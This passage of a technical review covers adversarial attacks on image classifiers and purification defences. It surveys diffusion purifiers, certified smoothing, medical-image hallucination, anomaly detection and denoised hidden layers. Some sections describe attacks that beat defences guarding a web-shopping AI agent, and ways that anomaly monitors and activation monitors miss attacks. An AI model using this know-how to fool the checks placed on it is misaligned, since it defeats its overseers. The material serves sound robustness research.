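The better gradients also removed the need for attacks designed for diffusion models. With the same gradients, adding DiffAttack's extra loss made no difference to the majority-vote result on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, with another classifier, the plain attack was stronger, reducing DiffPure's accuracy to 32.81%, compared with 42.21% when the extra loss was added.

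The last column shows results for an attack that makes a different kind of change. Standard attacks alter each pixel almost independently of its neighbours, and random noise easily drowns out such fine patterns. Kassis and colleagues adapted a watermark-removal method that applies a smoothing filter with different weights at each pixel, which produces broad, gradual changes. They limited the changes by a learned measure of visual difference instead of a cap on each pixel, so the changes could exceed 8/255 and the results aren't directly comparable with the other columns. The results do show that voting among more copies doesn't help if the change survives in nearly all of them.

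### Realistic compression

Image compression can also serve as a purifier. The defender compresses the image, rebuilds it and classifies the result, hoping that compression discards the attacker's changes along with other details. *Keep It Real* compares two aims in training compression models. Low distortion means the rebuilt image differs little from the original. High realism means rebuilt images as a group look like natural ones, which a model can achieve by inventing plausible detail such as the texture of leaves.

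Under attacks designed for each model on ImageNet at 8/255, raising the realism setting increased one compression model's accuracy from 8.60% to 21.18% and another's from 12.20% to 21.10%. Accuracy with JPEG was 0.24%. The two models are deterministic, so randomness hidden from the attacker can't explain the difference, and the researchers argue that gradient masking doesn't either. However, most of their attacks ran for only ten steps, so accuracy could well be lower under a longer attack.

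The result seems to conflict with Liu and Wei's finding that closeness to the natural distribution does not predict robustness. Both could be true if the realism setting also changes how strongly the model compresses an attacker's perturbations. Measuring one model's compression rate at both settings would test this. In either case, the benefit does not come from recovering the original image, because the leaves the model invents differ from those in the photograph.

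### Cheap transformations and agents that read web pages

In the previous section, a diffusion purifier protected a shopping agent much better than simple filters did when the attacker did not know about the defence. Lin and colleagues also tested attackers who did know. These attackers had the same limit on how much they could change the image, but they optimised each attack through the defence on the page being attacked. The agent's accuracy fell from 40.0% to 8.3% with JPEG compression as the defence and from 39.6% to 12.1% with added random noise, so most of the protection had depended on the attacker not knowing about the defence.

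Under attack, the diffusion purifier's accuracy fell from 87.5% to 57.5%. A variant that added more noise to most of the page fell only from 89.2% to 80.8%, but it lowered accuracy on clean pages by 5.3 points instead of 3.0. The accuracies under attack are upper bounds, and two further results suggest that the true values are lower. Running the attack three times as long, with a restart, lowered a similar purifier's accuracy by another 15 points on a sample of 20 pages. On ten other pages, raising the perturbation limit from 8/255 to 24/255 did not reduce the diffusion purifier's accuracy. That may be chance with so few pages, but it is also a warning sign of obfuscated gradients.

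One purifier in the comparison estimates from each input how much noise to add, so it contains a kind of anomaly detector. The detector missed the smooth perturbations. Its estimate for the attacked photo was only about 1% higher than for the clean one, even though the attack changed the agent's decision. When the two were matched for performance on clean pages, a fixed noise level gave 75.0% accuracy against attackers unaware of the defence, and the estimated level gave 56.7%.

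### When noise earns a guarantee

All the accuracies so far could fall if someone finds a better attack. Randomized smoothing, a method that Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, analysed, gives a figure that no attack can lower. The defender adds Gaussian noise to many copies of the image, classifies each and outputs the most common label. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, p₁ the probability of the most common label and p₂ that of the runner-up. No change with an L2 length below

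R = (σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)]

can alter the output. As before, Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. Since p₂ can be at most 1 − p₁, *Consistency Regularization for Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers* (2020) also gives the simpler bound σΦ⁻¹(p₁). With σ = 0.5 and p₁ = 0.9, the certified radius is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64. With p₁ = 0.99 it is 1.16.

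The proof needs only the noise. An attacker who changes the image by δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ but cannot change its shape. If the move is short compared with σ, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, so most copies that were likely before are still likely, and the classifier treats them exactly as it did before. In the worst case, the probability of the top label falls from p₁ to

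Φ(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − ‖δ‖/σ),

where Φ is the inverse of Φ⁻¹. For the example above, a change of length 0.5 can lower the probability from 90% to no less than 61%. It reaches 50%, where another label could win, only at 0.64.

*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Anisotropic Randomized Smoothing* (2022) states this result for "any deterministic or random function" applied after the noise. The function can include a diffusion model. The guarantee does not require a data manifold to exist, and it holds even if the model produces unnatural images or moves them far from the originals. The diffusion model matters only because ordinary classifiers do badly on noisy images, so denoising first raises p₁.

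In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) combined an existing diffusion model with an existing classifier, without retraining either. *Beyond Classification* (2025) describes how the defender adds noise of variance σ² = (1 − α)/α, multiplies the result by √α to match the noisy images the diffusion model was trained on, then denoises and classifies it. For σ = 0.5, α is 0.8. The method certified 71% accuracy on ImageNet at an L2 radius of 0.5. The best earlier method had reached 57%, and the same approach with earlier denoisers had reached 41%.

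*DiffSmooth* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) added a further round of smoothing after purification and raised the best certified accuracy at a radius of 1.5 from 36.0% to 53.0%. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (Shpilevskiy, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) extended the guarantee to purifiers that use the input repeatedly while turning pure noise into an image. It treats each use as a noisy measurement and applies methods from data privacy to bound how much all the measurements together can reveal about the input.

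The certified changes are small. An L2 change of 0.5, spread evenly over a typical ImageNet input of 224 by 224 pixels, alters each colour value by about a third of one step on the 0 to 255 scale. More noise allows larger radii but hides more of the image from the classifier. The defender must also estimate p₁ by sampling. According to *Certified Adversarial Robustness Within Multiple Perturbation Bounds* (2023), Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per image and accepted a 0.1% chance of a false certificate. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, this procedure cannot certify a radius above about 3.8σ.

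Because of that limit, DiffPure has no such guarantee in the standard test. Its usual noise on CIFAR-10 corresponds to σ ≈ 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1, and an attack that changes every value by 8/255 has an L2 length of 1.74, more than ten times σ. No vote over purified copies could certify accuracy at that distance, however good the diffusion model. Kassis and colleagues leave certified defences out of their study because the certified radii are small and the defences require a lot of sampling.

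The function after the noise can be anything, including a monitor that answers "alarm" or "no alarm". An attacker could not then switch off a confident alarm with a change shorter than R. But the same proof applies to a confident "no alarm". If the monitor passes an ordinary input with p₁ = 0.9 and σ = 0.5, it must also pass everything within 0.64 of that input, including any real anomalies.

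## Medical images: when a generative model repairs away the disease

Purification removes the anomalies that a radiologist reads a scan to find. Tumours and small strokes are rare, so a generative model trained mainly on healthy scans may replace them with healthy tissue. Medical researchers have documented this in several kinds of image processing. They have also used it to find disease, by comparing a scan with the model's repaired version.

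### Tumours removed and tumours added

In *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation*, Cohen, Luck and Honari (2018) trained networks to convert one kind of brain MRI scan (FLAIR) into another (T1), which shows the same tissue with different contrast. They had 1,700 slices from synthetic scans, half of them with tumours, and held back 300 for testing. From the rest they built 11 training sets, varying the share of T1 slices with tumours from 0% to 100%, and trained three types of network on each. A separate classifier, 80% accurate, then labelled each translated test slice as showing a tumour or not. If the translations were faithful, the share labelled as showing tumours would not depend on the training set.

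CycleGAN, a type of generative adversarial network, was the most biased. It learns from unpaired images, so Cohen and colleagues could keep half the FLAIR images healthy while they varied the proportion of healthy images in the T1 set. Training rewards the generator for images that a discriminator cannot distinguish from the T1 set. If that set has no tumours, the discriminator can identify an image with a tumour as generated, so the generator learns to remove tumours. When every T1 training slice had a tumour, the generator added tumours to healthy brains.

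CycleGAN has a safeguard that should prevent this. A second network translates the result back to FLAIR, and training penalises the difference from the original slice a:

|f_back(f(a)) − a|.

If the first network removed all information about the tumour, the second network could not restore it. But the first network can encode that information elsewhere in the image, in a form that a doctor would not recognise as a tumour.

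The other two types of network learned from matched FLAIR and T1 slices. One was a conditional GAN, whose discriminator received both slices. The classifier's diagnoses changed less for this network, but the tumours in its output still grew as the share of tumours in training rose. The other, which was the least biased, had no discriminator and learned only to minimise the absolute pixel difference from the true T1 slice. It failed mainly when it had trained without tumours and the test slice contained one.

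That failure is the closest to purification, because purifiers are usually trained only on ordinary data. A network can evidently lose an unfamiliar feature even if its training does not reward realistic output. However, when trained only on slices with tumours, the same network could still translate healthy ones, probably because those slices also contain plenty of healthy tissue.

### Details lost in reconstruction

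An MRI scanner measures spatial frequencies, from coarse patterns to fine ones, and software computes the image from them. Skipping most of the measurements makes the scan faster, but many different images then fit the data. A neural network can fill in the missing information using what it learned from earlier scans.

Antun, Renna and colleagues (2019), in *On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction*, tested whether neural networks that reconstruct medical images preserve unfamiliar details. They added card symbols and letters to scans, simulated the measurements and checked whether the additions were still visible after reconstruction. They also ran a conventional method to check that the measurements were adequate. One network for CT scans, trained only on pictures of ellipses, lost every addition. An MRI network called DAGAN blurred them badly. Another, Deep MRI, preserved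 them even though it was trained on heart scans without any letters or symbols.

Deep MRI, however, was very sensitive to tiny perturbations designed to mislead it. Among the six networks in the study, those that were very good at preserving details tended to be very bad at resisting such perturbations, or the reverse. This would make sense if suppressing unfamiliar input removes both attacks and real details, but six networks with different designs are too few to establish it. The two problems can also combine, as in another test where specially chosen noise in the measurements made an added heart symbol gradually vanish from the reconstruction.

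Sometimes the information is already missing from the measurements the network receives. *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers pasted details from one brain scan into another, choosing details that barely changed the measurements. The reconstruction generally looked like the scan without the detail. A better network could not reliably solve this, because it would receive almost the same measurements with or without the detail.

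In *Mind the Detail*, Morshuis, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) studied knee scans whose measurements could fit either healthy or diseased tissue. Diffusion models tend to produce the more likely, healthy version, and rerunning them mostly gives similar images. Morshuis and colleagues instead searched for reconstructions that differed as much as possible in suspicious regions while still matching every measurement. With three such reconstructions per scan, an object detector found more of the known abnormalities than with three ordinary ones. Its average precision stayed the same or improved, so the gain did not come just from flagging more regions. They did not test whether doctors would benefit in the same way.

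Denoising a complete image can also hide lesions. In *One Step Is Optimal* (2026), researchers inserted lesions into low-dose CT images and used a mathematical stand-in for a radiologist to measure how easy they were to detect. The highest-contrast lesions were harder to detect after denoising in all 27 runs, but invented lesions did not clearly increase. Other systems do invent lesions. *On Hallucinations in Artificial Intelligence–Generated Content for Nuclear Medicine Imaging* (Xia, Bayerlein and colleagues, 2026) shows examples from denoised PET scans and warns that even experienced readers may be misled if they have no reference image.

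A synthetic scan can look realistic and still misrepresent the disease. In a reader study in *Dense Temporal Contrast Synthesis via Conditioned Latent Transport* (2026), four doctors compared synthetic contrast-enhanced scans with real ones. They rated one synthetic scan as indistinguishable in quality from the real scan, but all four judged that its errors in the tumour's position and extent would have a major clinical impact.

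Standard quality scores can miss such errors too. One common score, the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), is a logarithmic measure of the average squared error. Mai, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Safety of Deep Learning-Based Brain MRI Reconstruction*, calculated how much it changes when a lesion disappears. If the lesion fills a share f of the brain and the squared error there is r times the error elsewhere, the change in decibels is

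10 log₁₀(1 + f(r − 1)).

For a small stroke of 100 mm³, about 6 mm across, f is roughly 0.00007. Even with r = 100, erasing the stroke changes the score by about 0.03 decibels. Mai and colleagues reviewed 263 studies, and only 18 recorded both a pixel-based score and a reader's assessment of the same images.

Nobody knows how often reconstruction hides disease in practice. Mai and colleagues found one direct clinical observation in a comparison of fast and standard scans for 66 examinations. A possible small stroke was less visible on the fast scan, perhaps partly because that scan used thicker slices.

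### Keeping the difference

Losing a lesion does the most harm when the person reading the scan receives only the repaired image x̂. If the system also keeps the original x or the difference x − x̂, that person can see what the model changed. A removed lesion may stand out in the difference, so the repair can help find disease. Accelerated MRI has no complete original, but a system can keep the raw measurements and check other possible images against them, as Morshuis and colleagues did.

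In *AnoDDPM*, Wyatt, Leach and colleagues produced the repaired image with a diffusion model trained on healthy brain scans from 100 people. They added noise to a new scan for 250 of the model's 1,000 steps and then denoised it, which is essentially DiffPure's procedure. They marked a pixel as tumour if the squared difference between the original and denoised scans exceeded a threshold.

Chatterjee, Sivakumar and Mukhopadhyay (2026), in *Group Equivariant Diffusion for Anomaly Detection in Computational Cytology*, applied the method to microscope images of single cells. Their score is

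S(x) = ‖x − x̂‖² / (CHW),

where C is the number of colour channels and H and W are the image's height and width. S(x) is thus the mean squared difference, close to what MagNet's basic detector measures. For bone marrow, they trained on 9,185 normal cells and tested on 7,873 normal and 396 abnormal ones. For blood, they trained on 10,383 normal cells and tested on 4,450 normal and 3,532 abnormal ones.

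Rotating a cell's image doesn't change whether the cell is abnormal, but the plain method could give the rotated image a different score. Chatterjee and colleagues tried averaging the score over eight rotated and mirrored copies, either with separate random noise for each copy or with the same noise rotated to match. They also built the symmetry into the network. In the table, AUC is the probability that a random abnormal cell scores higher than a random normal one, so guessing gives 0.5. The other columns count the abnormal cells among the 400 highest-scoring cells.

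| Method | Bone marrow, AUC | Bone marrow, top 400 | Blood, AUC | Blood, top 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.500 | 19 | 0.500 | 177 |
| AnoDDPM | 0.633 | 57 | 0.694 | 311 |
| Eight copies, separate noise | 0.613 | 46 | 0.680 | 277 |
| Eight copies, matched noise | 0.684 | 78 | 0.678 | 285 |
| Symmetric network with attention | 0.679 | 67 | 0.720 | 325 |

These detectors could help a specialist decide which cells to look at first, but they are not reliable enough to clear a cell as normal. Given one normal and one abnormal cell, even the best detector gives the normal cell the higher anomaly score about three times in ten. The detectors rely on the difference between the original image and the model's reconstruction, which also contains normal variation that the model failed to reproduce.

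Averaging over the whole image makes small lesions harder to find, for the reason Mai and colleagues give. If a lesion covers 1% of an image and its squared error is ten times the error elsewhere, S(x) rises by only 9%. Healthy images may well differ from one another by more than that. A difference map, like the one Wyatt and colleagues used, shows where the error is and can reveal a lesion that the average hides.

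### How much noise to add

The noise level has the same trade-off as in DiffPure. The model reconstructs the lesion if there is too little noise, leaving only a small difference, but too much noise makes it replace healthy detail as well, which causes false alarms all over the image.

*Diffusion Models for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Fetal Brain Ultrasound* (Mykula, Gasser and colleagues, 2024) measured this trade-off. The model reproduced healthy images best with 50 steps of Gaussian noise, but its AUC for detecting anomalies was then 0.435, worse than guessing. The AUC rose to 0.638 with 250 steps and fell to 0.574 with 300. The test set had only 18 abnormal and 12 healthy images, so the exact figures are uncertain.

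The type of noise also matters. When Wyatt and colleagues used Gaussian noise on brain scans, large tumours survived and the AUC was only 0.60. Gaussian noise is equally strong at all spatial frequencies, but most of an image's content is in the low ones, so broad shapes remain visible after fine detail has gone. The smooth attack on DiffPure survived purification for much the same reason. Wyatt and colleagues switched to simplex noise, which has smooth patches of different sizes, and the AUC rose to 0.86. But on both of Chatterjee and colleagues' cell datasets, another diffusion detector did better with Gaussian noise than with simplex noise.

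There is also no single correct noise level. Two large tumours in Wyatt and colleagues' data needed very different levels, and at 750 steps of Gaussian noise the model produced an entirely different brain. They chose 250 steps by trying a range of values on their data. A developer looking for an anomaly that nobody has seen before has no examples for tuning the noise level.

One remedy is to use strong noise but change only the suspicious parts of the image. *Binary Noise for Binary Tasks* (Wolleb, 2024) does this on a compressed binary code for the image. At each denoising step, the method changes only the entries that the model rates as having a high probability of being wrong and copies the rest from the original. This preserves healthy tissue, but it also preserves any lesion the model misses. In Chatterjee and colleagues' comparison, the method did slightly better than AnoDDPM on blood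 (0.709) and much worse on bone marrow (0.551).

### Unfamiliar images with a high likelihood

Some generative models can also score an image without repairing it, by computing its likelihood (the probability density the model assigns to it). PixelDefend's detector flagged images with a low likelihood. But *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) found that an unfamiliar image can have a higher likelihood than the training data.

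Glow is a generative model that computes exact likelihoods. After training on CIFAR-10's photographs of animals and vehicles, it gave a higher likelihood to SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, than to CIFAR-10 test images. The CIFAR-10 images averaged 3.464 bits per colour value and the house numbers 2.389, where fewer bits mean a higher likelihood. Over the 3,072 values in an image, the gap is about 3,300 bits, so the average house number had a density around 2³³⁰⁰ times as high. A model trained on pictures of clothing likewise gave handwritten digits a higher likelihood than clothing. However, a model trained on house numbers did not give CIFAR-10 images a higher likelihood than house numbers.

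Nalisnick and colleagues found the same problem with PixelCNN, the type of model PixelDefend uses, so PixelDefend's detector would probably have accepted most of the house numbers as ordinary.

A model can assign high density to images it rarely produces. A standard Gaussian distribution in 3,072 dimensions has its highest density at the centre, but nearly all samples lie about 55 units away, because the region near the centre has so little volume. Nalisnick and colleagues traced part of the effect to the averages and variances of the datasets. Images with a similar average but less variation can lie closer to the centre than the training data.

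Researchers still disagree about the full explanation. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) lists two possibilities: the models estimate the density badly, or likelihood mostly reflects low-level features that different datasets share. *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (2024) attributes the effect to simple images that vary in few directions, because the density around them can be high even when their total probability is tiny. Its detector therefore uses both the likelihood and an estimate of the number of local directions of variation, and it beat likelihood alone.

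*A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) lists other repairs. Some correct for how simple the image is, or compare its likelihood under two models. Another, likelihood regret, measures how much adjusting the model to fit that single image would improve the image's likelihood.

Nalisnick and colleagues tested likelihoods, not reconstruction errors, so their result does not show that S(x) would fail on the same images. Likelihood and S(x) can disagree because, by Alain and Bengio's formula, a denoiser's correction depends on the slope of the log-density, not its height.

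Even a perfect density model may not be the best anomaly detector. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) gives an example in which ordinary data follow a Gaussian centred on 0 and anomalies follow one centred on 2, both with variance 1. The accurate model scores points by their distance from 0. Given one anomaly and one ordinary point, it ranks the anomaly as more unusual 86% of the time. A badly wrong model, centred far to the left, ranks 92% of such pairs correctly because it scores points as more unusual the further right they are. But if the anomalies were centred on −2 instead, the wrong model would rank 92% of pairs incorrectly, while the accurate model would still rank 86% correctly.

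## Fortified Networks: denoising the hidden layers

The purifiers described so far clean an image before a classifier processes it. In *Fortified Networks* (2018), Lamb and colleagues instead placed denoising autoencoders between the classifier's layers, so that each later layer works with a cleaned copy of the activations. This design is an early case of projecting activations onto a learned manifold.

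### The fortified layer and its training

Let h be the vector of activations at a hidden layer, meaning any layer between the input and the output. A fortified layer adds a little Gaussian noise n to h and passes the result through an autoencoder with encoder E and decoder D:

h → D(E(h + n)).

The rest of the network receives only this output. Lamb and colleagues trained the autoencoders and the classifier together, on clean images and attacked copies of them, to minimise

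L = L_c(y) + L_c(ỹ) + λ_rec Σ L_rec + λ_adv Σ L_adv,

where the sums run over the fortified layers. L_c(y) is the classification loss on the clean images and L_c(ỹ) the loss on the attacked ones. With these two terms alone, the method would be ordinary adversarial training. The other terms train the autoencoders:

L_rec = ‖D(E(h + n)) − h‖²

L_adv = ‖D(E(h̃ + n)) − h‖²

L_rec and L_adv are both averages over the training images, and h̃ is the attacked copy's activation at the same layer. L_rec trains the autoencoder to remove random noise, which by Alain and Bengio's formula means moving activations towards denser regions. L_adv trains it to map the attacked image's activation to the clean image's. In the white-box tests, the weights λ_rec and λ_adv were both 0.01.

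Only L_rec corresponds to projection onto a manifold of ordinary activations. L_adv needs pairs of attacked and clean images, as APE-GAN does, and it trains the autoencoder to undo a particular attack whether or not the attacked activation is unusual.

All four terms also change the classifier's weights. The classifier can lower the reconstruction losses by producing activations that are easier to rebuild, so the manifold and the autoencoder adapt to each other. An autoencoder added to a finished network would not have this advantage.

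### Why the hidden layers might be easier to clean

Lamb and colleagues expected the manifold to be flatter and simpler in the hidden layers than in pixel space, where the images of different classes form curved regions that wind around each other. A trained classifier gradually separates the classes, so a small autoencoder may be enough to describe where ordinary activations lie at a later layer. Flatness also helps because projecting an attacked point onto a flat surface cannot move it further from its position before the attack.

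Fortified Networks compares autoencoders of several sizes, some trained on MNIST images and others on a hidden layer of small MNIST classifiers. For each autoencoder, it divides the reconstruction error on attacked images by the error on clean ones. As the autoencoders got smaller, this ratio hardly changed in the hidden layer but dropped quickly in pixel space, so only a large autoencoder could distinguish attacked images from clean ones there.

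The advantage was smaller when measured by accuracy. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under attack was 81.80% with an autoencoder in the hidden layers and 79.77% with one that cleaned the input image.

### The accuracy figures

Most of the tests used the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which changes every pixel by the full permitted amount in a single step. Some used the multi-step PGD attack. The table compares the fortified networks with adversarial training alone. Limits on pixel changes are on a scale from 0 to 1, so 0.03 is close to the usual 8/255. Where Lamb and colleagues reported two baselines, the table shows the better one.

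| Dataset | Attack and limit | Adversarial training alone | Fortified network |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | FGSM, 0.3 | 96.36% | 97.97% |
| MNIST | PGD, 0.1 | 96.98% | 98.09% |
| Fashion-MNIST | FGSM, 0.1 | 89.10% | 89.86% |
| Fashion-MNIST | FGSM, 0.3 | 90.66% | 91.31% |
| Fashion-MNIST | PGD, 0.1 | 77.90% | 79.54% |
| CIFAR-10 | FGSM, 0.03 | 79.34% | 81.80% |
| CIFAR-10 | FGSM, 0.3 | 79.57% | 80.47% |

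The gains are between 0.6 and 2.5 points, but Lamb and colleagues concluded that their baselines, like earlier published ones, had been too weak. Just switching to a leaky ReLU activation function in every layer raised the accuracy of plain adversarial training on MNIST from 96.36% to 99.2%, which is higher than the fortified network's 97.97%.

Some of the gain also came from making the network larger. In a black-box test on MNIST, adversarial training alone gave 93.83% accuracy. Adding the autoencoder layers without either reconstruction loss raised this to 96.98%, and adding the losses raised it to 97.82%. The extra layers therefore account for about four fifths of the improvement.

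Another weakness is that Lamb and colleagues tested each network with the attack it had trained on, using identical settings. A network can learn to resist one attack by making that attack's gradients misleading. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, a review by Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019), notes that adversarial training with FGSM turned out to rely on this. The CIFAR-10 results look like a case of it, because raising the limit tenfold, from 0.03 to 0.3, barely changed the accuracy. The larger limit allows a change of 76 steps out of 255 at every colour value, which ought to do far more damage.

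In the same CIFAR-10 comparison, thermometer coding, the pixel-recoding defence, scored 80.97% at a limit of 0.03, less than a point below the fortified network. BPDA cut thermometer coding's accuracy to 30%, so a high score on this test proves little about robustness.

Lamb and colleagues checked for gradient masking. On Fashion-MNIST, PGD with a large enough limit reduced accuracy to zero, as it should. On MNIST, white-box and black-box attacks gave similar results, 97.97% and 97.82%. But the first check used PGD-trained networks, not the FGSM-trained networks that produced the best-known figures. They did not report the obvious additional test, PGD against an FGSM-trained network, or results for BPDA or a gradient-free attack.

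### What reconstruction training adds by itself

When Lamb and colleagues removed L_adv, the term that trains the autoencoder on attacked examples, but kept L_rec, accuracy on MNIST was 96.46%. That is 0.10 points above adversarial training alone, a difference of ten images in a test set of 10,000, which could easily be chance. Nearly all of the fortified network's advantage depended on L_adv.

Lamb and colleagues had a reason to expect this. Gilmer and colleagues' spheres have adversarial examples that lie exactly on the data manifold, and they accept that an autoencoder trained only with L_rec could not protect against all such examples. They hoped L_adv would help with these examples by moving activations away from points that are hard to classify, but they did not test it on the spheres.

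Fortified Networks states that its evidence for improved robustness is limited to fortified layers used with adversarial training. So its results give no reason to think that projection alone would make an ordinarily trained network robust.

### Reconstruction error in a language model that drifts

Lamb and colleagues also proposed using the reconstruction error as a warning signal. In their most interesting test, which involved no attacker, they trained a small recurrent language model on Wikipedia text, one character at a time, with a fortified layer between its hidden state and its output. During training, the model always received real text as context. When it generated text, it received its own earlier output, so mistakes could accumulate and lead to hidden states that never occurred in training.

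Fortified Networks divided the autoencoder's reconstruction error during generation by its error on real text. The ratio was 1.03 after 50 generated characters, 1.12 after 180 and 1.34 after 300. The error rose as the model moved away from familiar text, although nobody had trained the autoencoder to detect this.

These ratios compare averages, so their usefulness for an alarm depends on how much the error varies on real text. Suppose the ordinary error follows a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 20% of its mean. A reading 34% above the mean would then exceed about 96% of ordinary readings, but a reading 3% above it would exceed only 56%. An alarm could catch smaller rises by averaging over many characters, but it would react later. Lamb and colleagues describe the error as a reliable signal, but they do not give false-alarm rates for any threshold. They also note that a high error could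 come from either an attack or a harmless change in the kind of input.

### Late layers may already look ordinary

Fortified Networks cautions that unusual activations should be easier to recognise in later layers, where the manifold is simpler, but by then the attack may have done its damage and the activations may look ordinary again. This matters for any monitor of activations. Suppose an attacker changes a picture of a dog so that the classifier labels it a cat. The early layers may contain an odd mixture of features, but if the attack succeeds, the activations in the last layers may be much the same as those for a real cat. An autoencoder there would reconstruct them with low error.

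Lamb and colleagues give the extreme case of an autoencoder placed on the classifier's output probabilities. It could flag only unnatural combinations of probabilities, so it would miss an attack that makes the classifier output "99% cat", since ordinary cat images produce the same output.

Fortified Networks reported no known formal study of the effect, but Carlini and Wagner had already found something close to it when they tested another group's density detector, which used the last hidden layer. Attacked CIFAR-10 images usually scored as more typical than the originals.

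Xie, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, observed that the effect of a small change to an image grows as it passes through the network. In early layers the effect may be too small to distinguish from normal variation, and in late layers it may be large but resemble a different class.

Lamb and colleagues therefore recommended fortifying several layers, but they only partly followed this advice in their own tests. They fortified the first and last convolutional layers in the PGD tests, but only the last fully connected layer in the FGSM tests, including the one that gave 97.97%.

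### State reification

*State-Reification Networks* (Lamb, Binas and colleagues, 2019) extended the method to recurrent networks, which carry a hidden state from each step of a sequence to the next. Small errors in this state can build up. As an alternative to the autoencoder, the paper used an attractor network, which updates the state repeatedly until it settles at one of a set of learned resting points.

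One task was to read ten binary digits and report whether the number of ones was odd. The task requires only two states, "odd so far" and "even so far", but a network's activations can take any value in between. The network trained on 256 of the 1,024 possible sequences. The version with the attractor network did better than a version with the same extra layers but no denoising loss, both on the other 768 sequences and on noisy copies of the training sequences.

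This kind of projection could hurt performance on tasks that need many distinct states, because it might merge them. Lamb and colleagues tested this by training a network to report whether a sequence has more ones or zeros, which requires distinguishing about 2l states for a sequence of length l. The attractor network did not hurt performance at any length, but it did not help on long unfamiliar sequences.

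They also repeated the CIFAR-10 experiments with PGD at a limit of 0.03. When the attack went through the whole defence, no network kept more than 45.0% accuracy. The accuracy reported under FGSM a year earlier was 81.80%. The networks differed, but much of the gap is probably due to the weakness of the earlier attack.

The new tests included a baseline with the same number of units. After 200 attack steps, this baseline had 32.2% accuracy and the version with denoising autoencoders had 41.5%, a much larger gain than in 2018. The gains were much smaller on two ResNets, which are deeper and more accurate classifiers. Adding a single autoencoder raised accuracy from 37.87% to 39.20% on one and from 43.28% to 44.06% on the other.

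Lamb and colleagues tried two attacks designed for the defence on a network that had 40.1% accuracy under ordinary PGD. Accuracy rose to 67.1% under the first attack, BPDA, but this shows only that its approximation was poor, since an attacker can differentiate through these autoencoders directly. The second attack left out the random noise and reduced accuracy to 38.2%, so the noise had been obstructing PGD slightly. That is still 4.8 points above the 33.4% of the baseline of the same size. This gain is the best evidence that denoising hidden layers helped, though Lamb and colleagues again ran no gradient-free attack.

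### Denoising without a model of the manifold

Xie and colleagues worked on ImageNet and did not model ordinary activations at all. They had noticed that an attacked image produces activity all over a network's feature maps, including regions with nothing relevant in them. Their denoising block smooths this out by replacing the feature vector at each position i with a weighted average over all positions j in the same image:

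yᵢ = (1/C) Σⱼ f(xᵢ, xⱼ) · xⱼ.

The weight f is larger for positions with similar features, and C normalises the sum. A learned linear layer then processes the average, and the block adds the result to the original features. Xie and colleagues trained the whole network on attacked images.

Adding four such blocks raised accuracy under a 2,000-step white-box attack from 39.2% to 42.6%. The perturbation limit was 16/256, about four times the usual one for ImageNet. Blocks with the same number of parameters but no averaging did worse, so the gain did not come only from a larger network. However, the attacker had to make the network predict a randomly chosen class out of 1,000, and would probably succeed more often if any wrong class counted.

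The blocks also raised the adversarially trained network's accuracy on clean images, from 62.32% to 65.30%. Of the clean images it classified correctly, the network still classified about 63% correctly under attack without the blocks and about 65% with them. So most of the improvement in accuracy under attack could reflect a better classifier overall. The blocks did not noticeably change clean accuracy in networks trained only on clean images.

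Averaging alone did not work. Removing the learned linear layer lowered accuracy under a 100-step attack from 45.5% to 36.8%, and removing the connection that adds the original features back made training fail completely. Xie and colleagues concluded that denoising can also remove useful signals, so the network needs a way to combine the cleaned features with the originals. That connection also lets through part of the attacker's change, so the network still needs adversarial training.

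### CLIPure: cleaning the final embedding

*CLIPure* (2025) applied purification to CLIP, a pair of networks that map images and captions to vectors (embeddings) in a shared space. CLIP classifies an image by comparing the image's embedding with those of captions such as "a photo of a dog" and picking the closest. CLIPure first corrects the image's embedding in ten steps, each of which increases an estimate of its likelihood. CLIPure-Diff gets this estimate from a diffusion model of CLIP embeddings. CLIPure-Cos uses no generative model and instead measures how close the embedding is to that of "a photo of a", a caption that names no object.

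CLIPure's reported results were far better than those of any image purifier. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, CLIPure-Cos had 91.1% robust accuracy and CLIPure-Diff had 88.0%. On ImageNet at 4/255, they had 72.6% and 65.0%, while the best adversarially trained classifier in the comparison had 59.6%.

A programming error produced these figures, according to a revised version of the paper. Each purification step follows a gradient, so an attacker who differentiates through the step needs second derivatives. A software setting had left them out, so the attack used incorrect gradients. One small warning sign was that CLIPure-Diff's accuracy on photographs of cars was slightly higher at 4/255 than at 2/255, which its designers had attributed to randomness.

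CLIPure-Cos's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 3.32% under the gradient-free Square Attack. Its designers found that it had seemed so accurate on clean images because its very large steps mostly cancelled out. The gradient of the cosine similarity is always perpendicular to the embedding, so one large step turned the embedding far to the side and the next turned it back. After ten steps the embedding pointed roughly where it had started, which means the purifier had done almost nothing.

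CLIPure-Diff kept 74.61% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under Square Attack but only 0.1% under BPDA. Its likelihood estimate uses random noise, so it is another randomised defence that looks strong against a gradient-free attack. The revised paper also contains a table from the original tests that lists 94.6% for CLIPure-Diff under BPDA, so reporting a BPDA result doesn't guarantee that the attack was effective.

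The revised paper still calls CLIPure-Diff a new state of the art against black-box attacks, but the comparison is doubtful. An adversarially trained version of CLIP has 37.9% clean accuracy on the car photographs in one table but 80.08% in the black-box table, close to plain CLIP's 80.27%. The black-box baselines were probably plain CLIP listed under other names.

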